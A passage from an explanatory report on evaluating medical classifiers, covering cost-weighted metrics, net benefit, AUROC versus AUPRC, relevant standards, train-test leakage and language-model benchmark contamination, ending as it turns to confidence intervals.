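The classifier is better than calling everything benign if 10r + 190 is less than 100r, which requires r to be above about 2.1. It is better than referring everyone if 10r + 190 is less than 1,900, which requires r to be below 171. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 50 needless referrals should therefore prefer the classifier, while someone who thinks it is as bad as 500 should refer every patient.

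The two limits also follow from the patients' risks. Melanomas make up 32.1% of flagged lesions and 0.58% of unflagged ones (10 of 1,720). At a given r, referring a patient is worthwhile if their risk exceeds 1 / (1 + r). The classifier helps only if that cut-off lies between 0.58% and 32.1%, because otherwise its result should not change the decision to refer. Van Calster and colleagues use the same reasoning for ADNEX. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk of malignancy reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so r is 9.

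The limits on r depend on prevalence. If 0.5% of lesions are melanomas, r must be between about 22 and 1,791 for the classifier to be useful. A health service that sets r at 10 would therefore find the classifier useful in the clinic but would do better to leave it out of a phone app for the general public, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

Medical statisticians express the same comparison as net benefit, which credits each true positive and subtracts the false positives at their relative cost:

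net benefit = TP / n − (1 / r) × FP / n

With r at 9, the classifier's net benefit is 0.034, equivalent to finding about 69 of the 100 melanomas without any false alarms. A perfect classifier would score 0.05, the prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage, because it is unintuitive that a perfect score is not always 1 and changes with the class balance.

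### Whether anyone can set the weight

Many people will object to deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that anyone who sets such a number assumes we can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. The calculation also adds up harms to different people, so many small inconveniences can outweigh one person's life.

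The standard reply is that plain accuracy already contains a weight, r = 1, which counts both kinds of error equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves this. It defines regret as the average cost of a model's errors compared with perfect decisions, and shows that accuracy equals one minus twice the regret when both errors cost the same. At r = 1, the one-line program beats the classifier because it makes 100 errors rather than 200. So a developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy has also chosen a weight for missed cancers.

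This reply works against anyone who offers accuracy as the neutral option, but it is less effective against a critic who reports sensitivity and specificity separately and refuses to combine them. That critic must still decide whether to use the system. Choosing the classifier over referring everyone could reflect a judgement that r is below 171, but it could also reflect limited capacity, since a clinic with 300 free appointments cannot refer 2,000 patients however highly it values a life.

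The conclusion about the lesion classifier is the same for every value of r between 2.1 and 171, so it doesn't depend on defending r = 23 against r = 24, which the critic rightly says nobody can do. People can accept this conclusion even if they disagree about r by a factor of ten, or if they reject exact weights but agree that a missed melanoma is much worse than three needless referrals and not as bad as 150. Van Calster and colleagues report, in discussing ADNEX, that clinicians from different countries arrived at cut-offs from 5% to 40%, which correspond to r from 19 down to 1.5. A provider can document such a range, and others can challenge it.

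### Comparing models over a range of weights

The weight matters more when the choice is between two useful models. A second classifier might catch 95 of the 100 melanomas but raise 380 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 80.8% and its balanced accuracy 87.5%, both lower than the original's. Yet it would miss five fewer melanomas and raise 190 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice for anyone who sets r above 38.

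Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's regret over only the range of weights that experts consider plausible. The Brier score averages regret over every possible weight, including those that no clinician would accept.

They tested the idea on models that predict breast cancer, where doctors use the predicted risk to decide whether to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended cut-offs include 1.66%, 2% and 3%, so they averaged over cut-offs from 1.66% to 3%. One model was trained with an internal threshold of 2%. On the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, it did much worse than the other three models, at 0.0415 against 0.0263. Over the 1.66% to 3% range, it did best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. The ranking held when they moderately shifted the limits of that range.

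This result comes from one data set, and the method needs scores that people can treat as probabilities. It also assumes that the harm of missing a cancer stays the same across the range. But the result still shows that a general-purpose metric can lead a developer to reject the model that would serve patients best.

Current practice falls short of this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers on this type of classifier used it. AUROC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. Metrics such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

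### AUROC against precision-recall measures

For rare conditions, many machine-learning researchers prefer AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold, to AUROC. In TS 4213, ISO/IEC describe AUROC as poorly suited to imbalanced data and AUPRC as well suited to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

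Van Calster and colleagues reject this advice for medicine. They argue that AUROC is not misleading, because it is meant to measure only how well the scores separate the two groups, not the consequences of misclassification. AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC when positives are rare, but they attribute this to the metrics measuring different things, not to AUROC being inflated. AUPRC also depends on prevalence and does not directly count true negatives, the healthy patients whom a system classifies correctly.

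McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, analysed mathematically how a model's mistakes affect both metrics. They conclude that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC for imbalanced data, and that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. If melanoma were more common among a clinic's light-skinned patients, a developer who chose models by AUPRC might improve the system mainly for those patients.

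The critics have the better argument about the areas, but the worry that led people to AUPRC is sound. A hospital could not tell from an AUROC of 0.95 that 96% of the app's alarms are false. It can learn this from the precision at the actual threshold and expected prevalence, without an area that averages over thresholds nobody would use. Flores and colleagues add that both areas suit cases where decisions depend on each other because there is a fixed number of places, such as beds in intensive care. When the decision about each patient is separate, AUROC weights each type of error according to the model's own distribution of scores.

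This dispute may still affect the standards. On 29 May 2026, ISO/IEC registered a broader draft, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), to replace TS 4213.

### What the standards and frameworks ask for

Most of the advice on metrics in TS 4213 is optional. Developers "should" not use accuracy to compare models unless the classes are "reasonably balanced", and they should report the numbers of true and false positives at representative thresholds. ISO/IEC also describe trivial baselines, such as a program that always predicts the most common class, as useful but not sufficient as the only comparison. However, evaluators "shall" report the basis for selecting their approach when there are more than two classes or when one item can have several labels. Neither requirement applies to a two-class system like the lesion classifier.

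The draft prEN 18281 is stricter on some points. When classes are imbalanced and the metric is sensitive to imbalance, users must apply balanced accuracy, averages that give each class equal weight, or another established remedy. They must also make every calculation fully reproducible. CEN-CENELEC warn that no single metric fits every vision task and that the right one depends on what counts as success. For accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1, the draft refers readers to ISO/IEC 4213.

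A provider that applies the draft's compulsory remedy for imbalance still needs the cost argument, because the remedy may set a weight that the provider has never considered. On the test set, one missed melanoma lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, while one false alarm lowers specificity by a nineteenth of a point. Balanced accuracy therefore counts a missed melanoma as heavily as 19 false alarms (r = 19). At a prevalence of 0.5%, it would set r to 199, even if the provider considered a missed melanoma equally harmful at both prevalences.

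Reproducibility is easier to achieve, and it matters because small choices change the result. Two teams that use different numbers of bins can report different calibration errors for the same model. But a reproducible result can still come from the wrong metric, so reproducibility supports the case for a metric but doesn't establish any step of it.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) is the most detailed guide to choosing a metric. It is a framework for image analysis, published as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Methods* in 2024. Users begin with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of what matters to the field, what the target objects look like, how balanced the data are and what the algorithm can output. They then follow a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics, with warnings about their pitfalls.

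One such pitfall is treating the problem as the wrong type of task. If a photograph contains a harmless mole of 9,900 pixels and a melanoma of 100 pixels, a system that outlines the mole perfectly but misses the melanoma would score 99.5% on the Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap between predicted and true areas. If the purpose is to find every lesion, the developer should count lesions instead of pixels.

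The framework grew out of a workshop in December 2020 and a Delphi process, in which organisers survey experts repeatedly and give them feedback between rounds until opinions converge. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a companion paper, describes four surveys and a group that grew to 62 members. The organisers first chose experts through relevant societies and for their previous work on metrics, then recruited more to cover a wider range of applications. The resulting consensus is good evidence of what specialists consider a mistake, but weaker evidence that systems chosen using the framework do better in use, because a survey of opinions cannot test that. Van Calster and Collins also belonged to the consortium, so their later guidance is not a fully independent confirmation.

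Specialists disagree about F1. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, recommends that researchers justify their metrics by the task and by the clinical implications of each type of error, and it describes F1 as particularly important for imbalanced data. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues examined, however, F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria. A model with incorrect probabilities can have a higher expected F1 than the correct model, and F1 is neither purely statistical nor able to account properly for the consequences of errors. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome group. The makers of the lesion classifier should also report sensitivity, specificity and precision at the chosen threshold, because clinics can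 use these figures for planning.

### One number or several

A single combined score makes it easy to rank models or set a threshold, but it hides trade-offs. An example in TS 4213 has three classes, A, B and C, with 436, 4,305 and 223 cases. The classifier is right in 85.9% of all cases but recognises only 65 cases in class C, or 29.1%. Its average F1 is 87.6% when the classes are weighted by size and 63.9% when they are weighted equally. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that the system fails on most of class C, which would be the most important fact about it if C were melanoma.

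Weights inside combined scores can also be hard to read. TS 4213 offers a version of F1 called Fβ, in which β states how much more important sensitivity is than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

With β = 2, the lesion classifier has an F-score of 66.2% instead of 47.4%. But a user who sets β to 2 because misses seem twice as bad as false alarms has multiplied the false negatives by four, since the formula squares β. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this non-linearity makes it hard to build a value judgement into an F-score, or to work out later which judgement it reflects. A weighted sum is more transparent, though it becomes unwieldy with many metrics.

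They favour separate reporting because it gives users and inspectors more to examine. The provider must still judge priorities when it sets a minimum for each metric, since a strict minimum for sensitivity and a lenient one for precision give sensitivity more weight. Separate figures therefore don't remove the need for a written reason. A combined score can still help developers choose between models, provided that the final report includes its parts. The choice of metric also affects robustness results, because the same blur can reduce a system's performance more on one metric than on another.

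Separate scores for groups of people matter for the same reason. Suppose ten of the 100 melanomas in the test set were on dark skin and the classifier missed five of those ten. Its overall sensitivity would still be 90%, but it would be 94% for light skin and 50% for dark skin. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate, so the report should include the counts, the uncertainty and a statement that the data cannot support a claim of equal performance.

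Groups can differ on one metric and not on another. If the classifier had 90% sensitivity and specificity for both groups but melanoma was rarer in one of them, its precision would be lower for that group. A larger share of that group's alarms would be false, even though the system recognised melanomas equally well in both. Whether this is a defect depends on which harm matters. A provider worried about missed cancers should compare sensitivity, while one worried about needless biopsies also needs to compare false positives.

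### Tasks with no single right answer

All of these metrics assume that each case has one correct label. If the lesion system also wrote a letter to the patient's doctor, many different letters could be good, so there would be no single correct letter to compare its output with. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18281 distinguishes tasks with an objective reference from image generation, which has no unique correct output, and from tasks such as captioning, where evaluators must judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

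A metric that counts shared words can give a high score to a medical letter that says the opposite of what it should. If the correct finding is "no sign of melanoma" and the system writes "sign of melanoma", every word it wrote appears in the reference and only one word is missing.

Metrics for image generation often compare whole collections of images. The Fréchet Inception Distance uses a neural network to extract features from real and generated images, then measures the distance between the two sets of features. A low distance suggests that the generated images look realistic as a group, but it does not show that any particular image matches the user's request. A tool that drew realistic melanomas when a teacher requested benign moles could therefore score well.

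The metric for such tasks can still be derived from the system's purpose, but it usually depends on human judgement. For the doctor's letter, the serious harm is a delayed referral, which could be caused, for example, by a reversed finding or a missing recommendation. The makers could ask dermatologists to check each letter against a written list of such errors, then report the share of letters with at least one. The known weakness of this metric is that the dermatologists may disagree. TS 4213 suggests measuring agreement between labellers with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If kappa is low, the list needs clearer definitions before anyone relies on the score.

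CEN-CENELEC also distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which measures how well a system does its task on labelled data, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures its effect in an application. For the letters, an extrinsic test would check whether doctors who received them referred the right patients. This is slower and more expensive than counting errors in the text, and the doctors' skill would affect the result. But it measures something closer to the harm, and could reveal letters that contain every required fact but present them in a way that a busy doctor misreads.

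## When test data are independent of training data

Even a well-chosen metric gives a misleading score if the test set repeats cases from the training data, such as the same moles. Developers often report that their test data were "separate", which can mean three different things.

### Disjoint, independent and representative

Training and test data are disjoint if no record appears in both. They are independent if the test cases carry no information about particular training cases beyond the fact that both come from the same population. In a melanoma dataset, for example, melanomas in the two sets will look alike, and the classifier is supposed to learn that shared appearance. Independence fails when a test photograph resembles a training photograph for a narrower reason, such as showing the same person's arm. Test data are representative if they resemble the cases the system will be used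 on.

Each property can occur without the other two:

- A hospital has two photographs of every mole, and the developers put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The sets are disjoint, but every test mole is familiar, and the hospital's pictures look nothing like those from the phones on which the app will run.
- A program estimates skin cancer risk from five yes-or-no questions. Its developers draw training and test patients at random from a clinic for the elderly, then sell the program to universities. The samples are independent, but they aren't disjoint, because five questions allow only 32 sets of answers and unrelated people give identical ones.
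- Developers test the classifier on a random sample of its own training photographs, all taken in the clinic that will use it. This test set is perfectly representative and otherwise worthless.

The questionnaire also shows that deleting every repeated record can be a mistake, because doing so would remove the most common answers from the test set and leave mainly unusual patients.

To keep a test set representative, developers usually use stratified sampling, which gives each set the same share of, say, melanomas or women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that stratifying by gender, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together takes a very large data set. Less demanding versions match each share separately but can get the combinations wrong, which could hide poor performance for Black women, for example. Stratifying doesn't make the test set independent of the training data, since two photographs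 of one melanoma can go to different sets without changing the share of melanomas in either.

### How much a leak can hide

Data leakage is information that reaches the model or its developers during development and makes the test score higher than performance on new cases. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test photographs for the lesion classifier have near-duplicates in the training set, and the classifier gets all 200 right. It was right about 1,800 lesions in total, so it was right about 1,600 of the other 1,800. The reported 90% hides an accuracy of 88.9% on new cases. In general,

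reported accuracy = d × accuracy on duplicates + (1 − d) × accuracy on new cases

where d is the share of test cases with a duplicate in training, here 10%.

A loss of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy can accompany a larger loss in another metric, depending on which class the duplicates belong to. If 50 of the duplicates were melanomas, the classifier would have caught 40 of the 50 new melanomas, so its sensitivity on new cases would be 80% instead of the reported 90%. Specificity would fall only from 90% to 89.1%.

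Leaks are common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had found errors across 17 fields. The errors affected 294 papers, and every field had cases of leakage. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. These totals do not give a rate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reports of errors rather than sampling papers at random. They regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

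The main ways to lose independence, with a remedy for each, are:

| Cause | In the lesion data | Split or check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | One photograph saved twice, once cropped | Compare image content across the sets and inspect close matches by eye |
| Several records per person | Two moles on the same patient | Put all of a patient's records in one set |
| Shared sites or devices | Most melanomas come from one hospital's camera | Hold out whole sites, and check whether file properties alone predict the label |
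| Neighbouring times or places | Photographs from one session under the same lamp | Train on earlier cases and test on later ones, or hold out whole blocks of time or territory |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Extra copies of melanomas, made before the split | Split first, then fit every step on the training set alone |
| Features that encode the answer | A surgeon's pen mark beside the lesion | Remove anything that will be missing when the system makes its prediction |

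### Near-duplicates

HAM10000 is a public collection of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs that many researchers use to train classifiers. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that the photographs show only 7,470 lesions, some from several angles or at several magnifications. DermaMNIST, a popular version with shrunken images, split the collection by image, so 641 lesions appeared in both the training and the test set, in 886 images. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that 765 lesions appeared in more than one subset of another existing split of HAM10000.

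This is easy to fix if each image has a lesion number. Abhishek and colleagues moved every image of an affected lesion into the training set, which kept all the data but made the test set smaller. They also checked the lesion numbers. They used software to rank all pairs of images by similarity, then inspected the pairs with different lesion numbers among the 1,000 most similar. They found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion, seven of which had one image in the training set and the other in a different set. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so probably few others remain.

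Searching for test images that duplicate training images requires a suitable measure of similarity. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, first tried a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's rough pattern of light and dark. It flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that contained no duplicates, because all chest X-rays have roughly the same pattern. They then shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, correlated the images pixel by pixel, and counted a correlation of at least 0.98 as a duplicate. In the Nickparvar collection, the most widely used set of brain-tumour scans, 460 of the 1,600 official test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. A stricter threshold of 0.995 still flagged 432, so the result depends little on the threshold. None of the 460 was an exact copy of a training file, so a search for identical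 files would have missed them all.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine types of network, then scored them with and without the 460 duplicate images. Unexpectedly, removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on average. The duplicates may have been slightly harder than the other images, or the training may have been too short for the networks to memorise individual scans. The worked example assumed that the classifier got every duplicate right, which need not be true of real data.

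Removing duplicates left two other leaks in place, so it did not show that the duplicates were harmless or that the original scores were sound. Of the 201 test images that the team could match to an anonymous patient number, 192 came from patients who also had images in the training set. The other leak involved the images' sources.

### Several records per person

Test accuracy can be inflated when the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) shows this using brain scans of 200 people, each randomly labelled as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease. When the researchers split the data by individual slices of the scans, so that the same person could be in both sets, three networks predicted the random labels with about 95% accuracy because they had learned to recognise people and recall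 their labels. When the researchers split the data by person, accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance.

Developers can check their own split by shuffling the labels between patients, retraining, and testing. If the score is clearly above chance, the system is recognizing patients from the training data. The check misses some other leaks, because shuffling also breaks any link between the label and the hospital or camera. A system that relies on such a link would pass.

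With the real labels, the networks of Yagis and colleagues scored 66% to 69% on new people but 94% to 99% when the data were split by slice. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, found a larger difference in recordings of brain activity. They cut each person's recording into two-second segments and trained a network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8% when they split the data by segment and 53.0%, indistinguishable from guessing, when they split by person.

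The same team then trained a network to detect epileptic seizures, and the difference shrank to 14 percentage points (79.1% against 65.1%). Each patient in that data set had segments with and without seizures, so the network could not detect seizures just by recognising the patient. Leaks of this type inflate accuracy most when each person has only one label, as in most diagnosis.

Overlap between training and test data also inflates accuracy less when the task is easy. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They compared a split by patient with a split by image, matching the two for size and for the number of tumours of each type. The split by image raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. All four networks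 already scored above 92% on new patients, so there was little room for a larger increase. The difference still matters, because small increases in accuracy can hide large differences in error. For ResNet50, balanced accuracy was 93.9% on new patients and 98.2% with the split by image, so the average error rate was more than three times as high on new patients. Its calibration error was about nine times as high.

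The data contained no exact duplicates, so a search for identical images would not have revealed a problem with this split. Li and Oluwadare could not determine how much of the increase came from recognising a patient's anatomy and how much from scanner settings that a patient's slices share. The distinction matters for understanding the networks, but the remedy is the same because splitting the data by patient removes both effects.

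Many researchers do not use that remedy. Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 studies that used deep learning to identify disorders from brain recordings, and only 17 clearly avoided the problem. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray studies, found that four of 16 publications confirmed that the data were split by patient. It recommends that editors treat a failure to report this as a warning sign.

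*Design of a feature-optimized hybrid CNN–Transformer model for melanoma-vs.-non-melanoma classification* uses 25,331 images from ISIC 2019, a public skin-lesion collection. The collection lacks complete patient identifiers, so the study splits the data by image and does not claim a split by patient. Images of the same patient may therefore be in both the training and test sets, and the size of any such leak is unknown. Grouping images by lesion number helps only in part, because two moles on the same patient can still end up in different sets. A better test would use newly collected images from patients who contributed nothing to the training data.

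Training and test sets can sometimes share people. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception where the claim concerns cases with the same kind of dependence. If an app monitors the same patients' moles year after year, its makers may test it on later photographs of patients whose earlier photographs were used to train it. They must then limit their claim to such patients.

### Sites, devices, times and places

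In the brain-tumour collection, the images without tumours came from a different source than the images with tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model only on file properties, such as the size in bytes, the dimensions and the compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. ResNet-50, trained on the images themselves, scored 96.7%, and the best network scored 98.9%.

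The networks had no access to the file properties, but an image's source also affects its pixels, for example through characteristic brightness or framing. The comparison shows that a model could do nearly as well by recognising the source, so a score in the high nineties is no evidence that the networks recognised tumours. It does not prove that they used such cues.

The ISO/IEC specification TS 4213 calls this a "channel effect", meaning a characteristic of the data that reflects how they were collected. Its example is a system that must distinguish cats from dogs when all the cat pictures are high-resolution and all the dog pictures are low-resolution. One remedy it suggests is to balance the channels, so that each camera or hospital supplies a similar mix of classes. The lesion classifier could learn to detect rulers, because doctors may be more likely to lay a ruler beside a lesion that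 worries them.

Splitting the data by patient does not fix this, because file properties also reveal the diagnosis for new patients. Testing at a site that supplied no training data often does. The chest X-ray collection that Vangala and colleagues used for comparison shows why. File properties predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 99.2% within the training data, but only 49.6%, no better than chance, on the official test set. A network that relied on that shortcut would therefore have failed the test. In the brain-tumour collection, file properties predicted the diagnosis in both sets.

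Whether training and test data can come from the same hospitals depends on the claim being tested. If only the hospitals that supplied the training data will use the lesion classifier, new patients from those hospitals are the right test. If the makers want to sell it elsewhere, they need to hold out whole hospitals, and results from a single outside hospital may not hold at others. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) reports on dental models trained at each of two centres and tested at the other, but describes the result as a measure of transfer between those two. It cites Youssef and colleagues, who argue that hospitals should repeat validation wherever they deploy a model.

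Data described as external may also overlap with the training data. The Nickparvar collection was built partly from SARTAJ, another public brain-scan collection, and contains 82.9% of SARTAJ's images. A researcher who trains a model on Nickparvar and reports external validation on SARTAJ is mostly reporting accuracy on the training data.

Test data can also depend on training data through closeness in time or space. A system that predicts future events should not be trained on data later than its test cases, because such data won't be available when it is used. Developers usually choose a cut-off date, train on earlier data and test on later data. In maps and satellite images, two adjacent patches of the same field are almost the same case, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Developers can hold out whole blocks of territory instead. The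 Princeton University list includes a review of satellite imaging in which all 17 papers had dependent training and test sets.

### Preprocessing and features that encode the answer

Suppose the makers of the lesion classifier have few melanomas and make five altered copies of each to give melanomas more weight in training. If they make the copies before splitting the data, versions of the same melanoma end up in both the training and test sets. Any step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing values or choosing which measurements to keep, also compromises the test set's independence if it comes before the split. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, identifies the same problem with labels generated by a model that has seen the full data set.

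Some of these steps do much more harm than others. Calculating the average brightness of all the photographs, including the test set, would reveal almost nothing about any one of them. Filling in missing values can be much worse if the procedure uses the outcome to guess them, because the guesses then contain information about the outcome.

Leakage has distorted research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and several papers claimed that complex machine-learning models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, evaluated their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of them contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models performed better. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had incorrectly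 reused a data set with filled-in values, and the fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome.

With the errors corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones gained more from them. A leak can therefore change which model looks best, so it is risky to rely on a flawed test even for ranking models.

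Features that encode the answer are harder to catch, because they appear in both the training and test sets however the data are split. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Brookshire and colleagues describe a data-mining contest in which patients' ID numbers helped to predict breast cancer, perhaps because the organisers had merged records from different institutions. Someone who knows the field has to check whether each feature would be available, and would mean the same thing, when the model makes a prediction. Training a model on one suspicious feature alone can help, since a very high score would suggest that the feature encodes the answer.

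### Splits for small data sets

A developer with only a few hundred patients may not want to set aside a fifth of them for testing, and can use cross-validation instead. It divides the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. Cross-validation does not prevent leaks by itself, and both the 95% for random labels and the 99.8% for dementia came from cross-validation that divided the data by slice or segment. Each part needs to consist of whole patients or, for claims about new hospitals, whole hospitals.

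Developers often also use cross-validation to choose settings, so the score partly reflects that tuning. TS 4213 suggests nested cross-validation, where an inner loop chooses the settings using only the training parts and an outer loop measures performance. It also warns that cross-validation does not assess the final model. Developers usually retrain on all the data at the end, so the model they sell has not itself been tested.

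### Language models whose training data contain the test

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Public test questions are on the web too, often with their answers, so the training data may contain the test, a problem researchers call contamination. The makers of the lesion classifier can compare two sets of photographs, but somebody testing another company's language model usually cannot see the training data. Rewording and translation make the problem worse, because a reworded or translated copy of a question can reveal the answer just as well as the original.

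A developer that has the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), typically looking for 13 words in a row. For a quarter of the benchmarks (standard public tests), the search flagged more than half of the questions. Removing the flagged questions mostly changed scores little. Some matches were harmless, for example where the training data contained the passage that a question was about but not the question itself.

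Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public mathematics test. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, but none from a set published after its release. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Oren and colleagues compare the probabilities a model assigns to the test questions in published and shuffled order. A model that was not trained on the test file should not assign a higher probability to the published order. A model that does has probably memorised the file. Testers can control the method's rate of false alarms, but they need access to the model's probabilities, and the method misses questions that appeared separately in the training data.

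A positive result from either method is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many points the model gained. A negative result is only weak evidence that there was no contamination, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or specific details of the problem, for at least some of the tasks. OpenAI also found faulty tests in many of the problems that models often failed, so scores could be too low for some problems and too high for others.

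Newly written test questions avoid direct overlap with the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores fell very little. This kind of comparison depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty, because harder new questions would lower the scores even of a model that had never seen the originals.

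New questions also soon stop being independent, because publishing them adds them to the next model's training data. Keeping them private delays this, though a tester who sends them to a company's servers has to trust the company not to train on them. Other researchers also cannot check a private test for mistakes or judge whether it is representative. A system with a narrow purpose can be tested more simply. If a language model wrote the lesion system's letters to doctors, the system's makers could test the model on cases the clinic saw after its training data ended.

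### What standards and regulators require

TS 4213 requires one of the three properties and recommends the other two. Test data "shall" contain no samples that overlap with the training data. Developers "should" use test data that represent the intended use, and "should" design evaluations to prevent information from leaking between the two sets. TS 4213 also forbids any use of test data in tuning, and recommends that reports describe known channel effects in the training data.

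The specification awkwardly defines leakage as occurring when an algorithm creates a model using information that is not in the training data. That covers missing values filled in with the help of the test set. It does not obviously cover the specification's own example, a system that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers and has several recordings of each person. The system can recognise speakers in the test set, but it learned their voices from the training data. The specification is still right to keep each person's recordings in only one of the two sets, even if the recordings differ.

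The AI Act reserves testing data for an "independent evaluation" but does not define "independent". A provider that put different photographs of the same patients in its training and test sets might argue that the data were separate, but it would struggle to show that the evaluation was independent, because networks can be very good at recognising people. Until there is a harmonised standard on accuracy, however, inspectors have no official list of the kinds of dependence to check for.

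The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* in January 2025. One of its ten principles is that training and test data should be appropriately independent, and it asks manufacturers to consider every potential source of dependence, including patients, data acquisition and sites. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued an earlier version with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2021. In January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA also asks manufacturers to explain in their applications how they kept the test data independent of development.

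The IMDRF's principles are not binding, and "appropriately" leaves room for judgement. A manufacturer with data from three hospitals could hold out one hospital's data, but it would lose perhaps a third of its training data and might produce a worse product. It could reasonably split the data by patient during development instead, and collect a smaller test set from a fourth hospital at the end.

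Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form for the written explanation. Researchers use it to argue that the test set was kept separate from training at every step, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak, but this was an easy test because they had already found those leaks. An outsider cannot verify the answers without the code and data. For the lesion classifier, an inspector could start by asking for the patient identifiers in each set and checking whether any appear in both.

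## Sampling error and repeated use of a test set

Even a test set that is fully independent of the training data gives only an estimate of how well a system will do, because it contains a limited number of cases. Another 2,000 patients from the same clinics would include slightly more or slightly fewer difficult lesions, and the lesion classifier might score 89% or 91% instead of 90%. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. If developers use test scores to choose between models, those scores can also be too high, for the same reason as tuning scores.

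### Confidence intervals

If a classifier's true accuracy is p, and its n test cases are independent of one another, its score varies from one test set to another with a standard deviation of

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a score of 90%, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points for accuracy on 2,000 lesions and 3 points for sensitivity on 100 melanomas. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, and it can fail badly on small tests. If a classifier caught ten melanomas out of ten, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%.

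The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the score. Its limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the observed score and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ten melanomas out of ten, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. The lesion classifier's results are:

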